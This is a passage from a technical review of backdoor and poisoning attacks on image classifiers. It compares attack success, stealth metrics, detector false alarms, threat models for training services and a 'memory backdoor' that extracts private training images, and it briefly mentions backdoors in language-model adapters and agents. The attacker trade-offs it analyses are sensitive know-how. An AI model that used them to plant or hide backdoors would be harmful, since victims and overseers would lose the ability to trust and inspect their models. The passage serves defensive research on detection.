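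Xu, Yang and colleagues reduced the conflict between benign accuracy and attack success by training a generative model to find natural variations, mostly in colour, that a classifier learns easily but doesn't need for recognising the object. The attack then needs fewer wrong labels. It reached at least 90% success on the main classification benchmarks and lowered benign accuracy by at most 1 point. On CIFAR-10, changing the labels of 0.5% of the images outside the target class gave 97.9% success. When only 0.1% were relabelled, benign accuracy fell by 0.2 points on average and by no more than 0.5 points in any class.

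The attacker still can't edit training images but does edit the images used to trigger the backdoor, and these show the variation more strongly than the relabelled ones. Let δ be the rate at which the model fails to give the target label to images like those the annotator relabelled, and let ε be the statistical distance between those images and the triggered ones. Xu, Yang and colleagues prove that attack success is at least 1 − δ − ε, which is 92% when δ = 0.03 and ε = 0.05. The bound does not cover benign accuracy, which they measured separately.

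This method reduces the conflict but doesn't eliminate it. On CIFAR-100, it succeeded 96.7% of the time at a rate of 1% but only 45.9% of the time at 0.1%. The older pattern also returned when each image could have several labels. On one such dataset, a simpler attack succeeded 87.5% of the time but lowered the source class's precision score to 74.8%. The new method kept that score at 93.5% but succeeded only 67.5% of the time.

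### The role of model capacity

Even when triggered and ordinary inputs are easy to separate, the model has to be flexible enough to learn both tasks. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied this by introducing the poisoned samples gradually. They trained models to minimise

(loss on clean data) + β·(loss on poisoned samples) + (penalty for complexity)

and raised β from 0, where the poisoned samples have no effect, to 1, where they count as in ordinary training. Multiplying their loss by β scales λ1 by the same factor. A backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs against β. A steep fall near β = 0 means that the model picks up the backdoor even when the poisoned samples have little weight.

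Flexible models had steep curves, and their loss on clean inputs hardly changed. Models with a strong complexity penalty learned the backdoor slowly, and some learned it only once β was close to 1. More poisoned samples and larger or more visible triggers made the curves steeper.

The study used ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, trained on the ten classes of Imagenette for 10 or 50 epochs (passes through the data). The trigger was meant to make the networks label each image as the next class.

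| Network and training | Success, 5% poisoned | Benign accuracy, 5% | Success, 15% poisoned | Benign accuracy, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 epochs | 41.6% | 95.9% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18, 50 epochs | 52.6% | 97.4% | 88.9% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50, 10 epochs | 72.0% | 97.8% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50, 50 epochs | 80.7% | 98.8% | 95.1% | 98.9% |

At 5% poisoning, the larger network with longer training did better on both tasks, and its backdoor worked almost twice as often as the smallest configuration's. Tripling the poisoning rate raised attack success in every configuration and changed benign accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Greater capacity lowers both R_s and R_b, which helps the attacker because the victim already has good reasons to choose the more capable model.

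For simpler classifiers, Cinà and colleagues found settings that kept benign accuracy high while the backdoor mostly failed. Fewer settings achieved both when the trigger was larger or more visible. These classifiers were flexible enough to learn the ordinary task but had little flexibility left for learning the backdoor. They recommend that defenders limit a model's complexity as far as possible and accept a small loss of accuracy.

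They also proposed using the initial slope of the curve to find safe settings without retraining a model on poisoned data each time. The slope, rescaled so that 1 means the fastest learning, was informative for the simpler classifiers but much less so for neural networks. For ResNet-18 after 10 epochs, the slope was 0.9955 at both poisoning rates, although the backdoor worked 42% of the time at one rate and 88% at the other.

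## Measuring detectability

Anyone with a test set can work out the standard and backdoor risks by counting labels. The perceivable risk also requires a detector, D. Li and colleagues specify only that D returns 1 when a person or a machine can recognise the sample as malicious, so researchers choose their own substitutes for it. Some measure how much the trigger changes the image, some ask people to inspect the image, and some search the trained model for traces of the backdoor.

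Tajalli and colleagues compare many of these substitutes in their October 2026 study. They separate how hard it truly is to tell a backdoored system from a clean one, which nobody can observe directly, from footprints, the differences that a particular metric picks up. A footprint is a quantity, so using it as a detector requires a threshold.

### Pixel distance

Suppose an image consists of n numbers between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. The mean squared error between the original x and the triggered image x′ is

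MSE = (1/n)·Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²

Researchers often convert it to a peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(1/MSE)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and each increase of 10 decibels corresponds to a tenfold reduction in MSE. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, 255² replaces the 1 in the formula, so PSNR is the same on either scale. The Euclidean distance changes with the scale.

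On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch has an MSE of 0.00264 and therefore a PSNR of 25.8 decibels. BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colour levels in the image, has an MSE of 0.0000897 and a PSNR of 40.5 decibels. The patch's squared error is about 29 times as large, a gap of 14.7 decibels.

Other distances can reverse this ranking. The ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, is 13.2 for the patch and 24.6 for BppAttack, because the patch leaves most pixels unchanged. The ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single value, is highest for patches. It is 0.81 for BadNets but only 0.035 for Grond, an attack that spreads a weak pattern over the whole image and has an ℓ1 distance more than six times that of the patch.

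PSNR also depends on the size of the image. DFBA uses a patch with a Euclidean size of about 3 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, but its PSNR rises from 25.3 on CIFAR-10 to 33.1 on Imagenette, because the same change makes up a smaller part of Imagenette's larger images.

### Structure and perception

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares blocks of two images instead of single pixels. For a block x and its altered version y, it multiplies three scores:

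- Luminance: (2·μx·μy + C1)/(μx² + μy² + C1)
- Contrast: (2·σx·σy + C2)/(σx² + σy² + C2)
- Structure: (σxy + C3)/(σx·σy + C3)

Here μ is the mean brightness of a block, σ its standard deviation and σxy the covariance of the two blocks. The small constants C1, C2 and C3 prevent division by zero. The index is the average over all blocks and ranges from −1 to 1, with 1 for identical images.

In a block with a mean brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, on the scale from 0 to 255, making every pixel 20 levels brighter gives an MSE of 400 and a PSNR of 22.1. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 20 gives the same MSE and PSNR. But the SSIM is about 0.98 for the brighter block, which keeps its contrast and structure, and 0.68 for the noisy one.

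Another metric, LPIPS, feeds both images to a neural network trained on ordinary photographs and measures the distance between the network's internal responses. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses AlexNet, an older network, as is common. On CIFAR-10, LPIPS is almost the same for the BadNets patch (0.0044) and WaNet's subtle warping (0.0043).

These metrics all need the original image. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard test suite for attacks and defences, adds some that don't compare matching pairs, such as BRISQUE, which rates the quality of a single image. For most attacks, *BackdoorBench* found little difference in quality between poisoned and clean samples.

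Researchers have sometimes used similarity scores in place of human judgement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, used a variant of SSIM that first aligns the two images. Their triggers scored above 0.99, against about 0.90 for an older attack. They concluded, without testing human viewers, that people would find the new triggers harder to see.

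### What people notice

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind LADDER and PASTA, used questionnaires to measure how detectable attacks are to people. They implemented ten backdoor attacks and ten adversarial-example attacks, in 23 settings overall, on six image datasets. Computer science students at three institutions filled in 1,526 questionnaires, usually with 20 images or pairs of images in each.

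The study divided participants into three groups. The first saw the original image next to a second image and said whether the two looked identical. The second saw three clean images from the same dataset, then judged single images as benign or suspicious. The third judged single images without any images for comparison.

| | Original shown | Reference images shown | Nothing shown |
|---|---|---|---|
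| Questionnaires | 504 | 512 | 510 |
| Judgements | 9,991 | 10,209 | 10,169 |
| Altered images detected | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Clean images flagged | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |
| WaNet detected | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| Square patch (TrojanNN) detected | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

Patches were the easiest to spot, at around 90% in every condition. Backdoor attacks that add noise to the whole image reached 70–80%, well above adversarial examples that add similar noise. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the noise, which backdoor attacks need because the model has to learn the trigger as a prominent feature. Clean-label attacks were also easy to detect, even though their labels looked right.

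One trigger, an Instagram photo filter, had the lowest PSNR in the study, at 12.6. Participants noticed it 98.6% of the time when they had the original. Without the original, they flagged it only 33–39% of the time, since a filtered photograph can look normal despite the large change to its pixels.

The numerical metrics showed the same limitation. Liu and colleagues calculated Spearman rank correlations between 24 metrics and the detection rates. This coefficient is 1 when two measures put the attacks in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Ignoring signs, the correlation for PSNR was 0.82 when participants saw the original, 0.59 when they saw reference images and 0.48 when they saw neither. The correlation for LPIPS fell less, from 0.78 to 0.64 and 0.59. Both metrics compare an image with its original, so it makes sense that they best predict the judgements of people who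 can also see the original.

The detection rates are probably higher than a real curator would achieve. Participants knew they were looking for altered images, and in the first condition only about 10% of the pairs were identical, whereas a curator has to check tens of thousands of images, nearly all of them clean. The study also enlarged the smallest images to four times their size.

Newer triggers can be much harder to see. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people who had learned what triggers typically look like picked the poisoned image out of five no more often than chance. LIRA's human testers did no better.

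### Traces inside the model

A trigger that people can't see may still have a detectable effect inside the trained network. An image classifier such as ResNet18 processes an image in layers, and each layer has many channels that respond to different patterns. The outputs of the layer just before the final decision are the image's features. If triggered images have unusual features, a program may be able to separate them from clean ones.

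The silhouette score measures this separation. For each image, let a be its average distance from the other images in its own group (clean or poisoned) and b its average distance from the other group. The score is the average of

(b − a)/max(a, b)

The silhouette score is near 0 when the groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. A score of 0.5 means roughly that images lie twice as far from the other group as from their own. Tajalli and colleagues calculate the score after compressing the features to two dimensions.

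A second metric, the discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance (DSWD), measures how far the trigger shifts the features along the directions that separate the classes. The silhouette score can miss an overlap when poisoned samples form several clusters, one for each original class, as they do with WaNet. The study therefore introduces a class-specific index, CDBI, which compares each of these clusters with the clean images of the target class:

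(spread of the clean images + spread of the cluster)/(distance between their centres)

CDBI is the average over the original classes. A higher value means more overlap and a smaller footprint.

Other metrics look for a few channels that carry the backdoor:

- UCLC is an upper limit on how strongly a channel can amplify a change in its input.
- TAC is the average change in a channel's output when an image receives the trigger.
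- TUP multiplies a channel's UCLC by the ratio of its TAC in the backdoored model to its TAC in a clean model, so that a large trigger doesn't raise the score merely by being large.

How detectable a backdoor appears depends on whether the metric takes an average or a maximum. DFBA hides its backdoor in one channel per layer, and on CIFAR-10 it has by far the highest UCLC (17.8) and TAC (413), which are both maximums. TUP averages over the channels of the last convolutional layer, and DFBA scores lower on it (10.2) than BadNets (16.2). In a layer of 512 channels, one extreme channel has little effect on the average.

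UCLC is the only measure that can be calculated from the model alone. The others require the trigger or a list of the poisoned samples, so they are tools for researchers who already know the attack. A defender with enough information to calculate the silhouette score, for example, would already know about the attack and would not need the score.

### Ten attacks on four datasets

Tajalli and colleagues applied these metrics to ten attacks. The last three columns below give each attack's average footprint as a percentile within each dataset, from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest).

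| Attack | Trigger | Attacker controls | Image | Features | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Blended image | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Warping | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Fewer colour levels | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Several patches | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Blended image | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
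| Narcissus (clean-label) | Optimised pattern | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond (clean-label) | Optimised pattern | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Style filter | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Patch | Finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack leaves the smallest trace in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the channels. Each was designed to leave little trace in that area, and none leaves the smallest in more than one. Retraining Adap-Patch and Grond 14 more times on CIFAR-10 gave the same pattern on most of the metrics, so their low scores are not due to one lucky run.

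The next table shows how well the attacks worked on ResNet18. Each cell gives benign accuracy at the higher poisoning rate, followed by attack success at the higher and then the lower rate, all in per cent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 94.7 | 73.3 | 59.2 | 87.7 |
| BadNets | 94.5 / 100 → 100 | 72.9 / 100 → 99.8 | 58.4 / 100 → 94.0 | 88.3 / 100 → 86.7 |
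| Blend | 94.3 / 99.8 → 94.8 | 72.4 / 99.7 → 88.6 | 58.2 / 99.4 → 84.2 | 88.6 / 98.9 → 73.5 |
| WaNet | 93.4 / 98.5 → 95.3 | 66.8 / 99.8 → 91.7 | 57.9 / 99.9 → 87.9 | 86.6 / 97.2 → 61.0 |
| BppAttack | 94.4 / 99.8 → 69.5 | 73.0 / 99.9 → 88.0 | 59.4 / 98.4 → 4.7 | 88.9 / 73.6 → 1.0 |
| Adap-Patch | 93.9 / 30.1 → 92.2 | 70.9 / 66.7 → 3.0 | 57.0 / 41.6 → 0.3 | 87.6 / 20.2 → 0.6 |
| Adap-Blend | 94.0 / 53.9 → 87.9 | 71.8 / 90.6 → 82.0 | 57.6 / 96.4 → 81.6 | 87.6 / 94.9 → 54.4 |
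| DFST | 95.0 / 100 → 100 | 73.6 / 100 → 99.9 | 59.2 / 100 → 99.8 | 88.7 / 99.5 → 99.7 |
| Narcissus | 94.4 / 100 → 98.9 | 73.0 / 70.9 → 33.1 | 59.0 / 98.8 → 99.0 | 87.8 / 86.1 → 13.6 |
| Grond | 94.7 / 92.9 → 76.6 | 74.7 / 58.7 → 43.5 | 59.0 / 76.3 → 74.3 | 87.0 / 60.2 → 1.8 |
| DFBA | 94.3 / 100 | 72.0 / 100 | 56.0 / 100 | 87.6 / 100 |

The higher poisoning rate was 5% and the lower one 0.3%, with a few exceptions. DFBA poisons no data. WaNet and BppAttack needed 2% instead of 0.3% on CIFAR-10. The clean-label attacks can poison only the target class, so their higher rate was 0.7% on CIFAR-100 and 0.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

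The study repeated the CIFAR-10 tests for most of the attacks on two other architectures. On VGG16, another convolutional network, the ranking of feature footprints was similar to that on ResNet18 (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.73). The ranking on a small vision transformer was less similar (0.35), partly because some attacks failed there. WaNet's success rate fell from 98.5% to 22.1%, and BppAttack's from 99.8% to 3.5%. UCLC and TAC rely on convolutional channels, so the study has no channel measurements for the transformer.

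### Quiet in the image, loud in the model

BadNets and BppAttack at 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10 make a useful comparison, because both backdoors work almost perfectly.

| | BadNets | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 100% | 99.8% |
| PSNR (higher is quieter) | 25.8 | 40.5 |
| Silhouette score | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| DSWD | 2.01 | 1.91 |
| TAC | 3.90 | 8.50 |
| TUP | 16.2 | 21.0 |

BppAttack is far less visible, but the network separates its poisoned samples from clean ones just as clearly. The silhouette scores differ by about 1%, less than the typical variation of about 3% between training runs. BppAttack has the larger footprint in the channels. The TUP result is the more reliable of the two channel measurements because TUP ranked the four attacks in the retraining test in the same order every time, while TAC typically varied by about 17% between runs.

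This is because a backdoor changes how the network processes the image. To label a triggered dog "aeroplane", the network has to move the image's features away from those of other dogs, however faint the trigger is. Similarly, as noted earlier, a change along a low-variance direction can be statistically conspicuous even when it is too small to see.

Across all 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, metrics tend to agree with others of the same kind but mostly not with those of different kinds. The table gives average Spearman correlations, signed so that a positive value means two metrics agree on which footprints are large.

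| Metrics compared | Within each dataset | All datasets together (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Image and image | 0.69 | 0.66 (0.43 to 0.80) |
| Features and features | 0.61 | 0.57 (0.42 to 0.65) |
| Channels and channels | 0.50 | 0.27 (−0.04 to 0.52) |
| Image and features | −0.09 | −0.11 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
| Image and channels | −0.28 | −0.24 (−0.41 to 0.07) |
| Features and channels | 0.42 | 0.35 (0.20 to 0.49) |

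The negative correlation between image and channel metrics suggests that hiding a trigger from people makes it more conspicuous inside the model. The evidence for this is weak because the interval includes zero, there are only ten attacks, and different runs of one attack aren't independent. The evidence is stronger that the kinds of metric aren't interchangeable. Average agreement is 0.50 higher within a kind than across kinds, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.62. Some metrics are calculated from others, which inflates the gap, but it is still 0.35 when those metrics are excluded.

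The choice of metric also determines whether stealth conflicts with effectiveness. There is almost no conflict when the footprint is measured in the image, since BppAttack and DFBA combine very small footprints with success rates close to 100%. When it is measured in the features and channels, the smallest footprints come with lower success rates. An attacker who fears only human inspection can therefore reduce R_p without raising R_b much, whereas one who fears a check of the model's features probably can't.

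### Why a failed backdoor looks stealthy

On Imagenette, BppAttack works fairly well at 5% poisoning and not at all at 0.3%. Its footprint in the model shrinks accordingly.

| | 5% poisoned | 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 73.6% | 1.0% |
| Silhouette score | 0.607 | 0.227 |
| DSWD | 1.34 | 0.04 |
| TAC | 59.2 | 0.39 |

If the network hasn't learned the trigger, a dog image containing it still has the features of a dog and lies among the clean dog images in feature space. The trigger also barely changes the channel activations. Metrics based on features or activations correctly detect little, but only because there is no working backdoor. Pixel metrics don't have this problem, since the trigger changes the image by the same amount whether or not the network responds to it.

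WaNet shows the same effect with the attack and poisoning rate held constant. Over five training runs on CIFAR-10, its success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. The two runs with weaker backdoors had TUP values of 5.5 and 6.6, while the other three had values between 8.9 and 9.6. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) similarly reports that five poisoned samples were too few to plant a backdoor in a language model's adapter, a small add-on to the model, and that a detector gave the same readings for that adapter as for a clean one.

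Tajalli and colleagues therefore recommend reporting footprints with attack success. When they repeated their rankings without the 15 combinations that succeeded less than 60% of the time, the same three attacks had the smallest footprints.

### Poisoned samples and attacked samples

Some attackers use a weaker trigger in training than afterwards, so the same attack has two different footprints in the image. These are the PSNR values on CIFAR-10:

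| | Poisoned samples (training) | Attacked samples (use) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Adap-Patch | 28.7 | 18.2 |
| Adap-Blend | 26.4 | 20.9 |
| Narcissus | 24.2 | 14.9 |

BadNets changes the image more than Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend do during training, but less than either does when the model is in use. The ranking of these attacks would therefore differ between a curator who inspects the dataset and a filter that screens inputs to the finished model. The left-hand column is the relevant one for R_p. Papers that report a single PSNR should state which trigger it applies to.

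The feature metrics also differ in the data they use. The study calculates the silhouette score from poisoned training data and DSWD from triggered test images. DFBA uses no poisoned training samples, so it has no silhouette score, but its DSWD on CIFAR-10 is 15.2, the highest of all the attacks.

### False alarms

R_p leaves out false alarms, so, as noted earlier, a detector that flags every image gets the maximum score of 1. Research on detection avoids this by counting both kinds of error. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, judge a detector by its true positive rate, which corresponds to R_p, and its false positive rate, the share of clean samples that it flags. Their detector sees the label as well as the image. Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, write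 the defender's problem for a finished model as:

maximise the true positive rate

subject to: false positive rate ≤ α

The defender chooses α in advance. Flagging everything now breaks the constraint for any α below 1.

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when poisoned samples are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned samples and flags 5% of clean ones. In a dataset of 50,000 images, most of the images it flags will be clean if fewer than 2,500 are poisoned.

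| | 150 poisoned (0.3%) | 2,500 poisoned (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples flagged | 142.5 | 2,375 |
| Clean samples flagged | 2,492.5 | 2,375 |
| Flagged samples that are poisoned | 5.4% | 50% |

R_p is 0.95 in both columns. With 150 poisoned samples, only about one flagged image in 18 is poisoned, so a flag is poor evidence against whoever supplied the image. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.3%. The detector may still be good enough for cleaning the data, because deleting everything it flags would remove about 5% of the victim's images and leave only seven or eight poisoned ones.

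*RPP* compares 13 detectors on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has twice as many images as its smallest. Against the BadNets attack, the detector TED caught 96.2% of the poisoned samples and flagged 4.8% of the clean ones. SCALE-UP caught 95.8% but flagged 44.0% of the clean ones. The perceivable risk, R_p, is 0.96 for both, although SCALE-UP raises about nine times as many false alarms.

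False alarms also occur on models without a backdoor. *IBD-PSC* (2024) tested its detector for triggered inputs on such models, and the detector flagged under 3% of ordinary images on CIFAR-10 and about 6% on a set of traffic signs.

Counting false alarms changes the interpretation of the human study. Participants with no reference images detected more altered images than those who had them (67.9% against 62.2%), and Liu and colleagues use this to reject the claim that altered images easily fool people who don't know the dataset. But the participants without references also flagged nearly twice as many clean images. The gap between the rates at which participants flagged altered and clean images was 44 percentage points without reference images, 50 with them and 71 with the original. The group without references was therefore worse at telling altered images from clean ones, but ranking by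 R_p would place it above the group with references.

### One number for one detector

R_p has a definite value only once the detector and its threshold are specified. In the tests in *RPP*, two detectors caught 0% of Narcissus samples and the best caught 95.6%, so no single detector's figure measures how detectable Narcissus is in general.

Detectability also depends on the rest of the dataset. Li and colleagues call an attack stealthier if it has a lower poisoning rate, but their D takes one image at a time, so adding more samples of the same kind doesn't change R_p. The performance of real detectors often depends on the poisoning rate. Qi and colleagues note that poisoned samples can be harder to separate by their features when there are few of them. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) found that its methods for recognising backdoored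 models did much better at 10% poisoning than at low rates.

The direction of a signal can even reverse as the poisoning rate changes. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested a score for how complex the data are around a sample. Poisoned samples tended to score higher than clean ones at low poisoning rates, but at 10% they all scored lower. A fixed threshold that caught poisoned samples at low rates would therefore miss them at 10%.

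A single R_p is therefore suitable for comparing triggers against one known check, such as a particular filter on a particular dataset. It doesn't measure stealthiness as a whole or the chance that the victim discovers the attack. If the victim uses several checks, the attacker needs a separate R_p for each, much as PASTA has separate penalties for visibility and attention. Adding these R_p values can count the same sample twice. If a curator and a program each catch 30% of the poisoned samples, together they catch between 30% and 60%, depending on how many samples both catch.

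## When detectability can be left out

An attacker who sets λ2 = 0 ignores the perceivable risk. Luzon and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when nobody is likely to notice the trigger. For example, they suggest that machine-learning-as-a-service platforms, which are largely automated, may not check for triggers at all.

If a platform certainly has no check, D(x′) is 0 for every trigger, so R_p is also 0 and λ2 has no effect. If it only might have no check, R_p can still matter. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that the platform screens for triggers, and has to choose between triggers A and B from the earlier example, with perceivable risks of 0.30 and 0.02. Multiplying by that 10% chance reduces these risks to 0.03 and 0.002. With λ1 = 1, the better-hidden trigger B now has the lower total only if λ2 is above about 3.9, ten times the earlier threshold. An attacker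 with little to lose from discovery can leave R_p out, but one who would face prosecution might still choose B.

The check in R_p applies to poisoned samples, whereas Luzon and colleagues' argument concerns attacked samples, because they expect that a custom image-recognition service won't monitor the inputs people send to the finished model. A platform could screen every training image without checking live inputs, or the reverse.

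### Honest and malicious services

In a backdoor attack, an automated platform may be an honest service that trains on data an outsider has poisoned, or it may be the attacker itself.

Suppose a shop collects product photographs from the public and sends them to an honest service, which trains a classifier on them. An outsider has submitted some photographs with a black square in the corner. Nobody at the service looks at the images, but the shop's own staff could have looked before uploading them. The perceivable risk is zero only if neither the shop nor the service has a check that could catch the square.

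After the upload, the shop can do much less. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) point out that these platforms limit what customers can see or change during training, which rules out many published defences. The defences are demanding even for a victim with full access. Of the eight compared in *Mithridates*, one needs an ensemble of 1,000 models and another slows training by a factor of 3 to 12.

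One proposed defence works without a detector. It estimates the poisoning rate at which a model starts to learn a backdoor, then searches for training settings that raise this rate without much loss of accuracy. In experiments, these settings made models 3 to 5 times as resistant, so a model that would have learned a trigger from 150 poisoned images might need 450 to 750. An attacker who faces no detector can therefore still fail, because the defence raises R_b. Limits on how many samples one person may contribute also help, since the attacker then has to create and maintain more accounts, an effort that the combined objective doesn't include.

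The customer can also be the attacker, for example when fine-tuning a language model (training it further on new examples). *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that the customer's dataset may look innocuous and that the resulting model may behave well until a trigger appears. Only the provider has any reason to inspect the training data, so if its automatic checks don't look for triggers, nobody else will. This version of the honest-service case therefore fits Luzon and colleagues' argument best.

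When a customer uploads clean data to a malicious training service, the service adds the trigger during training. The customer never sees the poisoned samples, so the service doesn't need to disguise them. It can also poison as much of the data as it wants. But it can't change the model's design, and Li and colleagues note that the customer can retrain the delivered model on a small set of clean local data.

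### Who can inspect what

Poisoned samples, the finished model and live inputs are three separate things to inspect, and different people have access to them.

| Situation | Poisoned samples | Finished model | Live inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim trains on an outsider's data | Victim | Victim | Victim |
| Honest service trains on poisoned data | Customer before upload, then the service | Service, and the customer if the model is downloadable | Whoever runs the model |
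| Malicious service trains a model and delivers it | Attacker only | Customer | Customer |
| Malicious supplier keeps the model and answers queries | Attacker only | Attacker only, though customers can test its answers | Customer, before sending them |

In the last two rows, the attacker can ignore the chance that someone will find the poisoned samples, but the other two columns still matter. A malicious service can safely train on a conspicuous yellow patch, but someone later has to put that patch in front of the customer's camera, where a guard or a program might notice it. Even when the supplier keeps the model, customers can process or filter images before sending them.

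The objective would therefore need a separate risk and weight for each column, and setting one weight to zero would leave the other two in place.

Dropping the weight on the detectability of training data may make the finished model easier to recognise as backdoored. An attacker who doesn't have to hide poisoned samples can use more of them, which usually makes the backdoor more reliable. But *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* found that its methods recognised backdoored models much better at 10% poisoning than at low rates. A malicious service that expects customers to scan its models would have a reason to poison fewer samples, even though customers couldn't count them.

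The second row depends heavily on the honest service's terms. If the customer can download the trained model, both parties can examine it. If the service keeps the model, the customer can only send test inputs and look at the answers, and ordinary test images don't contain the trigger. Only the service can then look inside the model, even if it has little interest in doing so.

### Backdoors without poisoned samples

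R_p is undefined for attacks without poisoned samples. Setting it to zero would make such an attack look perfectly hidden, which can be badly wrong. For example, DFBA, which edits a trained model's parameters, left the largest footprint in the model's features of the ten attacks that Tajalli and colleagues measured.

Tampered training code is a less clear-cut case because altered images do exist briefly. The code can apply the trigger to images in memory while it computes the loss, then discard the altered copies. The stored dataset stays clean, so a curator who checked every file would find nothing. Tools that remove duplicates or outliers before training don't help either, because they run before the attack starts.

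The code is then the thing to inspect. Luzon and colleagues report that their attack requires only a minor change to the training code, which can easily escape the checks participants in federated learning carry out. They still recommend inspecting the code and verifying its integrity. Both points can be right if current checks are superficial. Comparing the code line by line with a trusted copy would reveal even a minor change, but in this attack the server that distributes the code is the attacker, so participants would have to get the trusted copy from another source.

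D(x′) also can't represent the detection of backdoors in edited models, because its only input is an image. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that, in November 2026, Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by editing a model's stored parameters without retraining it. They concluded that reliable detection requires comparing the model's parameters with the originals. A suitable detector would therefore need both the model's parameters, w, and the originals, w₀, so a customer who never had w₀ couldn't use it.

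For these attacks, leaving out R_p is correct in the narrow sense that there is nothing for it to measure. The attack can still be discovered in the code or the parameters, but the formula has no term for that risk.

### The memory backdoor

Luzon and colleagues' own attack shows what an attacker gains by ignoring detectability. The memory backdoor makes a model store training images that the attacker later retrieves piece by piece. It targets data that an organisation never lets leave its systems, such as medical scans. The attacker can interfere with training but can't copy the images out directly, so they have to use the model to get them out.

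The attacker can use a conspicuous trigger that takes up the whole input or a more covert one that fits inside an existing image. Luzon and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the model's accuracy on ordinary images and the structural similarity (SSIM) between the stolen images and the originals.

| Network and images memorised | Accuracy, no backdoor | Accuracy, conspicuous | SSIM, conspicuous | Accuracy, covert | SSIM, covert |
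|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network, 100 | 61.1% | 61.5% | 0.83 | 57.2% | 0.48 |
| VGG-16, 200 | 65.2% | 63.3% | 0.72 | 38.5% | 0.20 |
| Vision transformer, 2,000 | 71.4% | 61.9% | 0.98 | 61.3% | 0.69 |
| Vision transformer, 5,000 | 71.4% | 62.2% | 0.92 | 60.5% | 0.59 |

The conspicuous trigger does better on both measures in every row. With VGG-16, hiding the trigger lowers accuracy by another 25 points and leaves the stolen images barely recognisable. A large λ2 would force the attacker to accept the results in the right-hand columns, so it matters a great deal here whether anyone monitors the inputs.

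Without a penalty for detectability, ordinary accuracy becomes the main constraint. Luzon and colleagues report that memorising 5,000 images lowered a model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 9.2 percentage points, from 71.4% to 62.2%, a loss of about 13% of its correct answers. The reported drop on VGGFace2, a set of face photographs, was 8.77%. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests, the BadNets patch lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.4 points. A patch adds one labelling rule to a classifier, whereas the memory backdoor makes it output pictures as well, using the same parameters, so the two tasks compete for capacity.

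A customer who expects about 71% accuracy would reject a model that scores 62%. In the notation of the earlier constraint, a target accuracy a* of 69% requires R_s to be at most 0.31, and this model's R_s is 0.38. The attacker would have to make the model memorise fewer images. The results for the two convolutional networks suggest that it might memorise one or two hundred while losing less than 2 points of accuracy, though different networks aren't directly comparable.

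Beyond 2,000 images, the transformer's accuracy hardly changed. At 12,000 it was still about 61%, but SSIM had fallen to 0.74. An attacker who has already accepted a loss of 10 points can therefore keep adding images, but quality falls. In the objective, R_s rises early and then levels off, while R_b keeps rising.

The accuracy limit also works only if the customer knows what accuracy to expect. The simple convolutional network in the table reached 61.1% without a backdoor. A customer who trained it in-house and used its accuracy as the standard, as Gu and colleagues describe, would accept the transformer containing 5,000 stolen images, because it scores a point higher.

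In other settings the attack reduces accuracy less. Luzon and colleagues extracted a whole medical dataset from a segmentation model, which marks regions in a scan, with a 3% drop in performance. Such a model's output is already the size of an image, so storing pictures conflicts less with its ordinary task. A language model that had memorised 10,000 programming exercises solved 28% of its test problems, down from 31%. In federated learning, the server can leave the targeted device's update out of the shared model, so the shared model's accuracy stays the same. R_s then no longer limits the attacker, which is why inspecting the code matters so much in that setting.

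### A simple detector for the memory backdoor

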